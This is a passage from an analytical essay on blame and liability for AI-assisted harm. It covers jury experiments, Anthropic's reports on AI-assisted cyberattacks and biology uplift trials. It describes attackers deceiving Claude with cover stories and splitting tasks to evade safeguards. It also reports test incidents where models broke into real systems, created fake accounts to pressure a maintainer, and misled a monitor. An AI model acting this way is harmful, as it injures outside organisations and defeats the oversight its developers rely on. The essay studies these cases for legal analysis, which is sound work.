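In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning system did the same job, but the story did not call it an AI. Whether the system was active then made no significant difference to how responsible participants rated the system or the driver. Participants in both studies described the system as a tool, so they apparently gave the AI some responsibility while denying that it could have any. The difference between the studies is clearer for the system than for the driver. The driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the non-AI system was active, and a larger follow-up might have found that drop significant.

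### Adding a developer to the story

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that was at fault. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the developer had failed to run adequate tests.

| What Brown asked for | Rating | User | AI | Developer |
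|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hack | Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| A hack | Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Money | Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Money | Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants did not divide a fixed amount of blame. Their ratings for the ordered hack add up to 215, and they blamed Brown essentially as much as in the version without a developer. Participants blamed the developer heavily in both stories, and about as much for failing to test as for ignoring its test results.

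When Brown asked only for money, adding the developer did lower his causality rating, from 51 to 38, and his blame rating, from 50 to 36. The AI's ratings also fell, by five to seven points, but not significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human party affects how people judge other humans but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because Brown's drops were only just statistically significant (p = 0.040 and 0.044) and a direct test did not show that his ratings had fallen by more than the AI's.

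In the story with the developer, Brown also went shopping and left the system unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. That detail should have made him look worse, so it probably doesn't explain why people blamed him less.

The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. When Brown asked only for money, his causality rating fell from 51 to 25 and his blame from 50 to 28 under this description, although his actions were the same. When he had ordered the hack, the description made no significant difference. A person's Shapley value can also change when another party is split into parts. This suggests that lawyers in an actual trial could influence a verdict by how they describe a system's parts.

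### Where mock jurors move the AI's share

Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, but a jury that apportions damages has to divide 100 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues studied this task with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. They first taught the participants a simplified legal test of fault, based on carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four cases, in each of which someone lost $100,000:

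- A fan shared fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her.
- A man with kidney disease followed an AI's diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
- An AI system that was supposed to fix a restaurant's website deleted a neighbouring business's data.

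Unlike the thief, none of the users or deployers in these cases meant to do harm. Jurors would presumably put much more of the fault on a user who did.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so most often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. Participants who believed the AI systems they use every day have minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so that belief does not seem to explain the result.

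Nguyen and colleagues then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100 per cent again. Three participants who had first divided it the same way in the leaked novel case moved the AI's 15 per cent in different ways. The last column shows what the victim would recover under several liability if the user had no money.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim recovers |
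|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| New answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 |
| New answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 |
| New answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportion to each other. Participant C moved fault to the victim and the user, and reduced the deployer's share.

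How often blame "leaks" in this way depends on which answer is the baseline. Compared with an answer like A's, the victim or the user took on extra fault in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). Compared with an answer like B's, the figure was 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The higher figure counts as leakage only if the deployer should be responsible for everything the AI does. The lower figure is how often removing the AI changed the balance of fault between the remaining humans and businesses.

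An analogy with employment law supports the stricter standard. An employer that is liable for what an employee did at work takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer above the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated an AI agent like an employee, its share would go to the deployer in the same way. No such rule exists yet for AI, and an employee, unlike an AI system, can also be sued.

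In the last stage, participants learned one of several rules for dividing damages and saw what their percentages would mean in dollars. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people would change their findings to get the victim more money, and few did. Of 258 judgments made under a rule where liability changes sharply at a set percentage of fault, ten crossed that threshold, compared with three of 131 in the control group. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to exactly 51, the lowest figure that would make it liable for everything, and explained the change with a fact that was not in the story. But participants didn't know which defendants could pay, and jurors who knew that a user was penniless might be more tempted to change their findings.

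Nguyen and colleagues argue from these results that negligent deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. The researchers admit that this rule could be hard on small developers. The participants were all graduates who judged the cases alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case before reaching a verdict.

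### Contributors who are easy to replace

Research on how people judge responsibility gives some support to developers who say that a competitor would have supplied the same help. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) suggest that the hacker in the heist film *Ocean's 8* seems more responsible for the gang's success than the pickpocket, because the gang could easily have found another pickpocket but not another hacker as good. AI systems that anyone can rent make a hacker's skill much easier to replace.

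Their experiments used a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. All three are needed, but the village may have others with the same trade who could have stepped in. If each possible replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, then

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each replacement has an even chance of being available, replaceability is 0.5 with one replacement, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three, so each extra replacement adds less to replaceability than the one before.

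People's ratings followed this pattern closely. In the model fitted to their answers from the first experiment, a craftsperson nobody could replace scored about 88 out of 100, and one who would certainly have been replaced scored about 60. Later experiments confirmed that people consider both how many replacements there were and how likely they were to be available. But some participants ignored replacements and held all three craftspeople equally responsible because the ship needed all of them.

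If people judge developers in the same way, the arms dealer's excuse will reduce the responsibility they assign to a developer but come nowhere near removing it. But Wu and Gerstenberg tested only good outcomes, and nobody in their village scenario did anything wrong. They predict the same pattern for harms and cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they decided as traders in a market. Traders can tell themselves that someone else would have made the deal. The experiment shows that people use this excuse, but it doesn't show that the excuse is a good one.

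### From ratings to desert

Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory and do not claim to show who deserves blame. Their findings can help predict verdicts, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. The findings also suggest that a jury may be quite ready to blame a developer that did not test its system.

Some of these ratings are poor evidence of how much blame people deserve. An innocent user doesn't deserve half as much blame just because a story describes his AI system as two components. The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. Wu and Gerstenberg asked some participants about gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, and the ratings followed much the same pattern. Nobody thinks a gear deserves praise, so those participants must have meant that it helped cause the outcome. People who call an AI assistant responsible for a crash may likewise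 mean only that it helped cause the crash.

Philosophers can't dismiss intuitions altogether, since arguments like Kaiserman's about the assassins depend on them too. An intuition is better evidence when it holds up under changes that ought to make no difference. The judgment that a user who orders a hack is seriously to blame held up in this way. The user's average blame rating was 87 in the second study, 88 when the story also included a careless developer, and 93 when the AI consisted of two components. Anyone who excused the user because the AI did the skilled work, or because the developer was careless, would have to explain why so many people are wrong about him.

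## What do AI-assisted cyberattacks show?

Carro and Lagnado's experiments used invented hacking cases in which the user either ordered a crime or had none in mind. Real attackers vary much more in what they can do themselves and what they leave to the AI. Most of the public evidence about them comes from Anthropic, which investigates criminal use of its Claude models. Anthropic can count Claude's operations but not the hours an attacker spent planning elsewhere, so its estimates of Claude's share of the work may well be too high.

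### A seller who could not write the product

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in the UK who had offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic concluded that the seller apparently could not have written the encryption or fixed faults in the program without Claude. If Anthropic is right, the seller would have had no ransomware to sell without Claude, though nobody tested what the seller could do alone.

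The seller decided to make ransomware and kept asking for more advanced versions, while Claude worked out how to build them. Anthropic does not report that the seller attacked anyone. The buyers decided whether to attack, and they could have gone to other criminals for ransomware, since people were renting it out long before Claude existed. So Claude may have been essential to the seller but made little difference to the buyers. A company whose files a buyer locked could easily show that the seller needed Claude to make this program, but it would struggle to show that the attack would not have happened without Claude.

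Like an AI developer, the seller supplies skill to strangers, but ransomware has hardly any honest use, even though the seller advertised it as "for educational and research use only". Under Judge Hand's test in *Peoni*, the seller might not be an accomplice to the buyers' attacks, because someone who charges a fixed price has no stake in whether the attacks succeed. English law avoids this problem because making or supplying a program intended for hacking is a separate crime. The seller is then the principal in that crime, much as Kaiserman recommends for people who contribute to harm.

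### One criminal instead of a gang

In the same report, Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

The extortionist is less clearly a novice than the hacker who breached 14 companies with vague prompts. Anthropic does not call the extortionist unskilled, and the extortionist gave Claude a file of preferred methods. But Claude's output still determined how to get into the networks, which data to take and, after an analysis of the victims' finances, how much money to demand. Anthropic thinks one person with an AI can now have the impact of a criminal team.

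The extortionist chose the goal and left much of the method to Claude, so this is a level 4 case. The extortionist is still the principal, like the thief in the running example.

### Spies who kept the important decisions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says humans had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign.

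The humans picked the targets. They also approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of what to steal. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Measured by time, the human did only 3 or 4 per cent of the work, but could have stopped the attack by refusing to approve it.

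The spies' approval also means that they intentionally exploited a flaw Claude found. They read about the flaw and told Claude to go ahead, whereas the thief in the running example never hears of the flaw his AI exploits. The spies' case falls between levels 3 and 4, because Claude proposed the means and they adopted it.

The attackers also needed their own skill. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results carefully. Novices can't do this, which is one reason an AI that is very useful to experts may be much less useful to novices.

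### A large share of the work and a small uplift

Claude may do 85 per cent of the work in an attack without making it 85 per cent more likely to succeed. A well-funded state group can hire hackers, and this one relied mostly on security tools that anyone can download. Suppose it would have broken into 16 per cent of its targets by hand and 20 per cent with Claude. For a target that the group would have attacked anyway, the uplift ratio U is 20/16, or 1.25. The chance that a successful break-in depended on Claude is then 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.20, however much of the work Claude did.

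An AI's help can also be indispensable when the user does most of the work. The ransomware seller handled the marketing and the customers, which might have been most of the work in the business, but could not have run it without Claude's help.

Saving labour can nevertheless matter to victims. Suppose the group could have attacked only 10 targets by hand, instead of 30 with Claude. Using the same invented figures:

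- by hand: 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 successful break-ins
- with Claude: 30 × 0.20 = 6 successful break-ins

The group then succeeds 3.75 times as often. If it would never have targeted a particular company without Claude, a break-in there certainly depended on Claude. A victim that cannot tell whether it would have been among the first 10 could argue from the average that the probability its break-in depended on Claude is 1 − 1/3.75, or 0.73, which is above one half. So a company robbed by an expert may be able to establish but-for causation by showing that the expert would not otherwise have had time to rob it.

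Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. In one case from that report, a data thief used AI agents to do nearly all the work of copying login credentials for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. But several of its cases involve spies and experienced criminals, so they are better evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

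### Lying to the system

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the spies lied to it, saying they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by itself.

A cover story is strong evidence against the user. People who invent one presumably expect to be refused if they tell the truth, so they can hardly claim they did not realise what they were asking for. If Claude could be responsible for anything, the lie would partly excuse it, because the task it was told about, helping a company test its own defences, is a good one.

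The lie also makes it hard to call the developer an accomplice, because nobody at Anthropic knew at first what the spies were doing.

A negligence claim, by contrast, depends on which types of misuse the developer should have expected. The extortionist had used much the same story as the spies, claiming to test networks under official support contracts. Anthropic published this in August 2025, a few weeks before it detected the espionage. It could therefore foresee that attackers would pose as security testers, although it did not know about the spies. The extortionist's story might explain the break-ins, but it did not explain the ransom notes, which Claude also wrote.

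Dividing the attack into innocent-looking requests is harder to guard against, because a filter that checks one request at a time will miss the crime. Anthropic says it eventually detected the spies because the attack was sustained, so a court would probably ask how well the company monitored whole accounts and how quickly it acted. Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

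Sometimes a developer can recognise a dangerous customer before their first request. In October 2024 Anthropic's automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without using them. But the person using an account is not always its owner. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen an AI access key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

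A user who truthfully claims to be a security tester may also be an attacker. One attacker in the same report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker was also extorting.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had alerted the two it could reach, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It later found a fourth incident.

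The models' exercise was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew this.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

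In these tests Anthropic was both the developer and the user. It set the goal of a simulated theft, and the models chose real targets in pursuing it. Anthropic employs people who know how to hack, so the models did not supply a skill it lacked. Yet the but-for question is easier to answer here than in any of the criminal cases, because nobody was trying to attack these organisations until the models did. There was also no criminal whose free choice could count as an intervening act.

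Anthropic first explained the incidents mainly as an operational failure in which the models believed what Anthropic had told them and so mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In a September 2026 assessment, it withdrew much of this explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model pieces of evidence from the incident, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had recognised only about 1 per cent as such in its written reasoning.

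In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the moment before Mythos 5 settled on its plan to publish the malicious program, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went on attacking just as often. It dropped the original plan only when it received a message stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

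If Mythos 5 had simply believed a false statement, it would resemble the child who gave the poison thinking it was medicine. Anthropic's later experiments make that comparison less convincing, though they do not show that the model is a moral agent. They matter more for what Anthropic should expect of its models. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but its pre-release tests had not indicated anything this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

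Some of the precautions would have taken little effort. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before the tests and monitored the logs as they came in. In July it thought the models would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had said which systems were off limits. Its later experiments suggest such instructions alone would not have been enough. A reminder about off-limits systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Under Hand's formula, the strongest complaint is therefore that the connection was left open, since a sealed environment protects outsiders whatever the model does.

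Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This promise about repairs does not settle who is to blame or who should compensate the three organisations. Irregular may also be responsible, but that would not reduce Anthropic's responsibility.

### When the tester opens the door

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, but it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It had not told the models to avoid the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

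In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, so a user could not avoid the problem just by choosing another developer's model.

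Here the user and the developer were separate, and the user knew that the model could reach real people. The technical paper that Willison quotes dates the incident to 25–28 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The institute therefore had some warning that a model in a hacking test might attack outsiders. It had a good reason to run the test, since a developer cannot guard against abilities that nobody has measured, but that reason does not necessarily extend to open internet access. The Record reports that the institute now requires its staff to justify such access rather than granting it by default.

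### Where the theories agree

| | Ransomware seller | Extortionist | Spies | Break-ins during tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the end? | The seller chose the product, the buyers the victims | The extortionist | The spies | The testers, but only a simulated theft |
| Who chose the means? | Mostly Claude | Claude and the extortionist | Claude, with the spies' approval | The models |
| Who had the skill? | Claude | Claude, and partly the extortionist | Both | Both |
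| What did the developer know? | That some users try to make such programs | That some users attempt such crimes | That attackers pose as testers | That it had asked for a simulated attack, but in its own tests not that the internet was open |
| What would have happened without the AI? | No product, but buyers could go elsewhere | Probably fewer victims, or a gang | Probably fewer attacks | No break-ins |

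The criminals are responsible under the theories of action, complicity and causation. The extortionist and the spies intended their crimes, were the principals in them, and helped cause them. The seller intended to make and sell ransomware, whether or not the law also counts the seller as an accomplice to what the buyers did. Neither the amount of work Claude did nor a lack of skill excuses any of them.

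On the facts it reports, Anthropic, the developer, was not an accomplice in any of the criminal cases, because it neither wanted the crimes nor knowingly let them continue. By the causal measures, however, its contribution ranges from very large for the seller's product to possibly quite small for a break-in that the spies would have attempted anyway.

The disagreement is sharpest over the tests. Nobody intended to break into a real company, so there was no principal offender for an accomplice to help. Yet the testers and their models caused almost everything that happened. By Davidson's criterion, the break-ins may even be the testers' own act, since they resulted from an instruction the testers gave intentionally.

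### A bill on reckless agents

U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to these incidents with a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 1 October 2026). Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley also says the bill would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

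Recklessness is a demanding standard because it requires awareness of the risk. Anthropic did not know that its test environment was connected to the internet, so it was probably careless at most. An American company that ran the UK institute's test, with the internet connection deliberately left open, would be easier to accuse of reckless deployment. The bill might also matter more for later incidents than for the first ones, because developers have now published evidence that their models attack real systems.

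The bill would add little against the criminals, who already break the law. American courts are unlikely to reach a hacker working for the Chinese state, so the victims of the espionage would have to show that Claude's design was reckless. Anthropic would reply that it had trained Claude to refuse such requests and that the spies had tricked the model.

Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. He called such an agent "a product" and said its makers should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it does serious damage. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for liability, which senators argued would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. But most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were wary of regulation. Roll Call reports that Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead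 of China or at least compete with it. This is an objection to burdening AI companies in general, and does not show that recklessness is the wrong standard.

The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed a safety commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments would not be enough.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended that companies preserve the reasoning that agents write as they work. Such records would help a court reconstruct what happened, but they can mislead. When Anthropic ran a new monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

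Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, questioned relying on criminal law because hacking statutes often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. He thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil claims. He also urged Congress to go further than Hawley by making developers strictly liable, or liable without proof of fault. Under that rule, Anthropic would have to pay for the damage its tests caused, whatever it knew about the connection. Applying the rule to the extortionist's crimes would be more controversial, because a developer could have to pay for a deliberate crime that it had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

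## How much skill has AI replaced in biology, and who answers for the risk?

An AI agent can carry out a whole cyberattack because every step happens on computers. Making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work with living material. A chatbot can give a novice information and plans, which are levels 1 and 2 of replacement, but the novice still has to do the laboratory work. Biology is therefore a test of how far information alone can replace skill.

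Tacit knowledge consists of skills and intuitions that people have but find difficult to document or teach. For example, a baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but this is hard to explain in a recipe. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. If they are right, an AI could be dangerous without replacing all of a novice's missing skill, because it could supply the judgement while the novice practises the rest.

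### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, this was the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus, but the virus they used does not cause disease. The developers' filters for dangerous biology requests were off.

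| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is weak evidence that the AI made no difference.

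Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the true figure is 1.4, the chance that a given success depended on the AI is only about 0.3, which is too low for a negligence claim. At the top of the range, the chance would be high enough.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than reading does. The models were of modest use to beginners even though they knew a great deal of biology. OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems.

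Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many novices had failed at a step that required no manual skill. One task began with choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

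So the success rate at the manual step may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56). The true figure could be lower, since people who chose badly might also have been clumsier. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and a developer can correct bad advice more easily than it can teach someone to handle cells. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

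### Novices at a computer

AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of biology problems to 10 people from non-scientific fields and 47 with technical backgrounds, who had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. This made a right answer about 3.5 times as likely; the paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On these results, the chance that a right answer given with AI access depended on the AI was about 0.7, more than double the figure for a typical laboratory task.

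Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the result less impressive. The AI alone often beat the novices using it. By Vaccaro and colleagues' proposed test, the AI had replaced the novices' skill completely, and their judgement was making the results worse.

The uplift disappeared on a long virology problem, where novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key research paper, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the paper was the reason, the AI mostly helped novices find the right source on other problems.

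Nearly 90 per cent of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. A developer that reads this finding can hardly claim later that it did not foresee novices getting past those safeguards.

### What developers report about current models

These trials used models from 2025. Most evidence about newer models comes from system cards, which developers publish when they release a model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second is close to a definition of skill replacement, because a model reaches it if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

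In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, though it found this hard to say with full confidence. It concluded that the model had not reached the second. It called the risk of catastrophe that remained with its safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

Three months earlier, Anthropic had asked five three-person teams of non-experts to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, but every plan had critical gaps. In a defensive exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. When Anthropic ran the exercise again with Mythos 5.1, the plant disease specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders couldn't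 reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. There were only five or six teams each time, so the results only suggest that AI can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge for someone who is already a biologist.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a research exercise on Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without it. The model mostly saved labour, since people who could do the job in three weeks already had the skill. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below the second threshold, but wants to know what result would have put it above.

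OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's independent assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up. Such comparisons are getting harder. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions are no longer informative about new models' abilities, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

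A system that operated laboratory equipment itself would take biology to level 3. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that OpenAI's system card already includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. None of the evidence so far shows an AI doing the physical work for a novice in a real laboratory.

For now, experts may gain more from AI than novices. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors forward. The known cases of worrying use also involve experts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). These users already had much of the skill, so a developer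 that worries only about novices would miss them.

### Answering for a risk

The catastrophe that developers fear has not happened. A user who tries to cause one is to blame even if he fails, and US federal law sets the same maximum penalty, life imprisonment, for developing a biological weapon and for attempting to develop one. Without a catastrophe, the developer has no victim to compensate, and a negligence claim requires damage. If the developer has done wrong, it is by exposing people to a risk.

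Exposing people to a risk can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, as when someone fires a gun into a crowd and misses. But drivers expose strangers to a risk of death every day, and we don't usually blame them. Driving is useful, careful drivers keep the risk small, and most of the people at risk benefit from roads too. A developer needs the same kind of justification, which is harder to give because the possible harm is so large.

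Suppose that in one year an AI system enables 2,000 thefts and frauds that would not otherwise have happened, and raises the chance that someone deliberately starts an epidemic from 0.10 per cent to 0.11 per cent. These figures are invented.

| | Thefts and frauds | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number added by the AI | 2,000 | 0.0001 |
| Loss from each | $100,000 | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss added by the AI | $200 million | $1 billion |

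The epidemic almost certainly won't happen, but the tiny rise in its probability adds five times as much expected harm as all the thefts and frauds together. Hand's formula therefore justifies any precaution against it that imposes little burden.

However, the uplift ratio is only 0.11/0.10, or 1.1. If an epidemic did occur, the chance that it depended on the AI would be about 0.09, so its victims would fail the but-for test. The ratio helps show whether an AI caused a harm that has already happened, but the decision to release a system should be judged by the rise in probability multiplied by the size of the harm.

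Even if the developer were certain to be held liable, it would not have enough reason to be careful. With $1 trillion in assets, it could pay no more than that in damages, so the added risk would cost it $100 million on average instead of $1 billion. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It is a strong argument for enforcing precautions before a catastrophe rather than relying on lawsuits afterwards.

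### Luck

If two developers released equally dangerous systems with equally poor safeguards, a user might start an epidemic with help from one system while, by chance, nobody tried this with the other. Many people would blame the first developer far more, although neither controlled what its users wanted. Similarly, we blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who encounters nobody. These judgments conflict with our tendency to think that people deserve blame only for what they control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in 1976.

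Michael Zimmerman, who rejected the idea of a fixed amount of responsibility, persuasively distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. The two developers are equally blameworthy, even though the first is to blame for the deaths as well as the release and the second only for the release. Compensation still has a purpose, since only the first developer has victims to compensate. But a developer cannot cite the absence of an epidemic as proof that it was careful.

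### Probabilities that nobody can check

A more serious objection is that the figure of 0.0001 has no good source, so someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing the number. If the true rise in probability were ten times smaller, the expected loss would be $100 million, less than the loss from thefts and frauds, and if it were ten times larger, the loss would be $10 billion.

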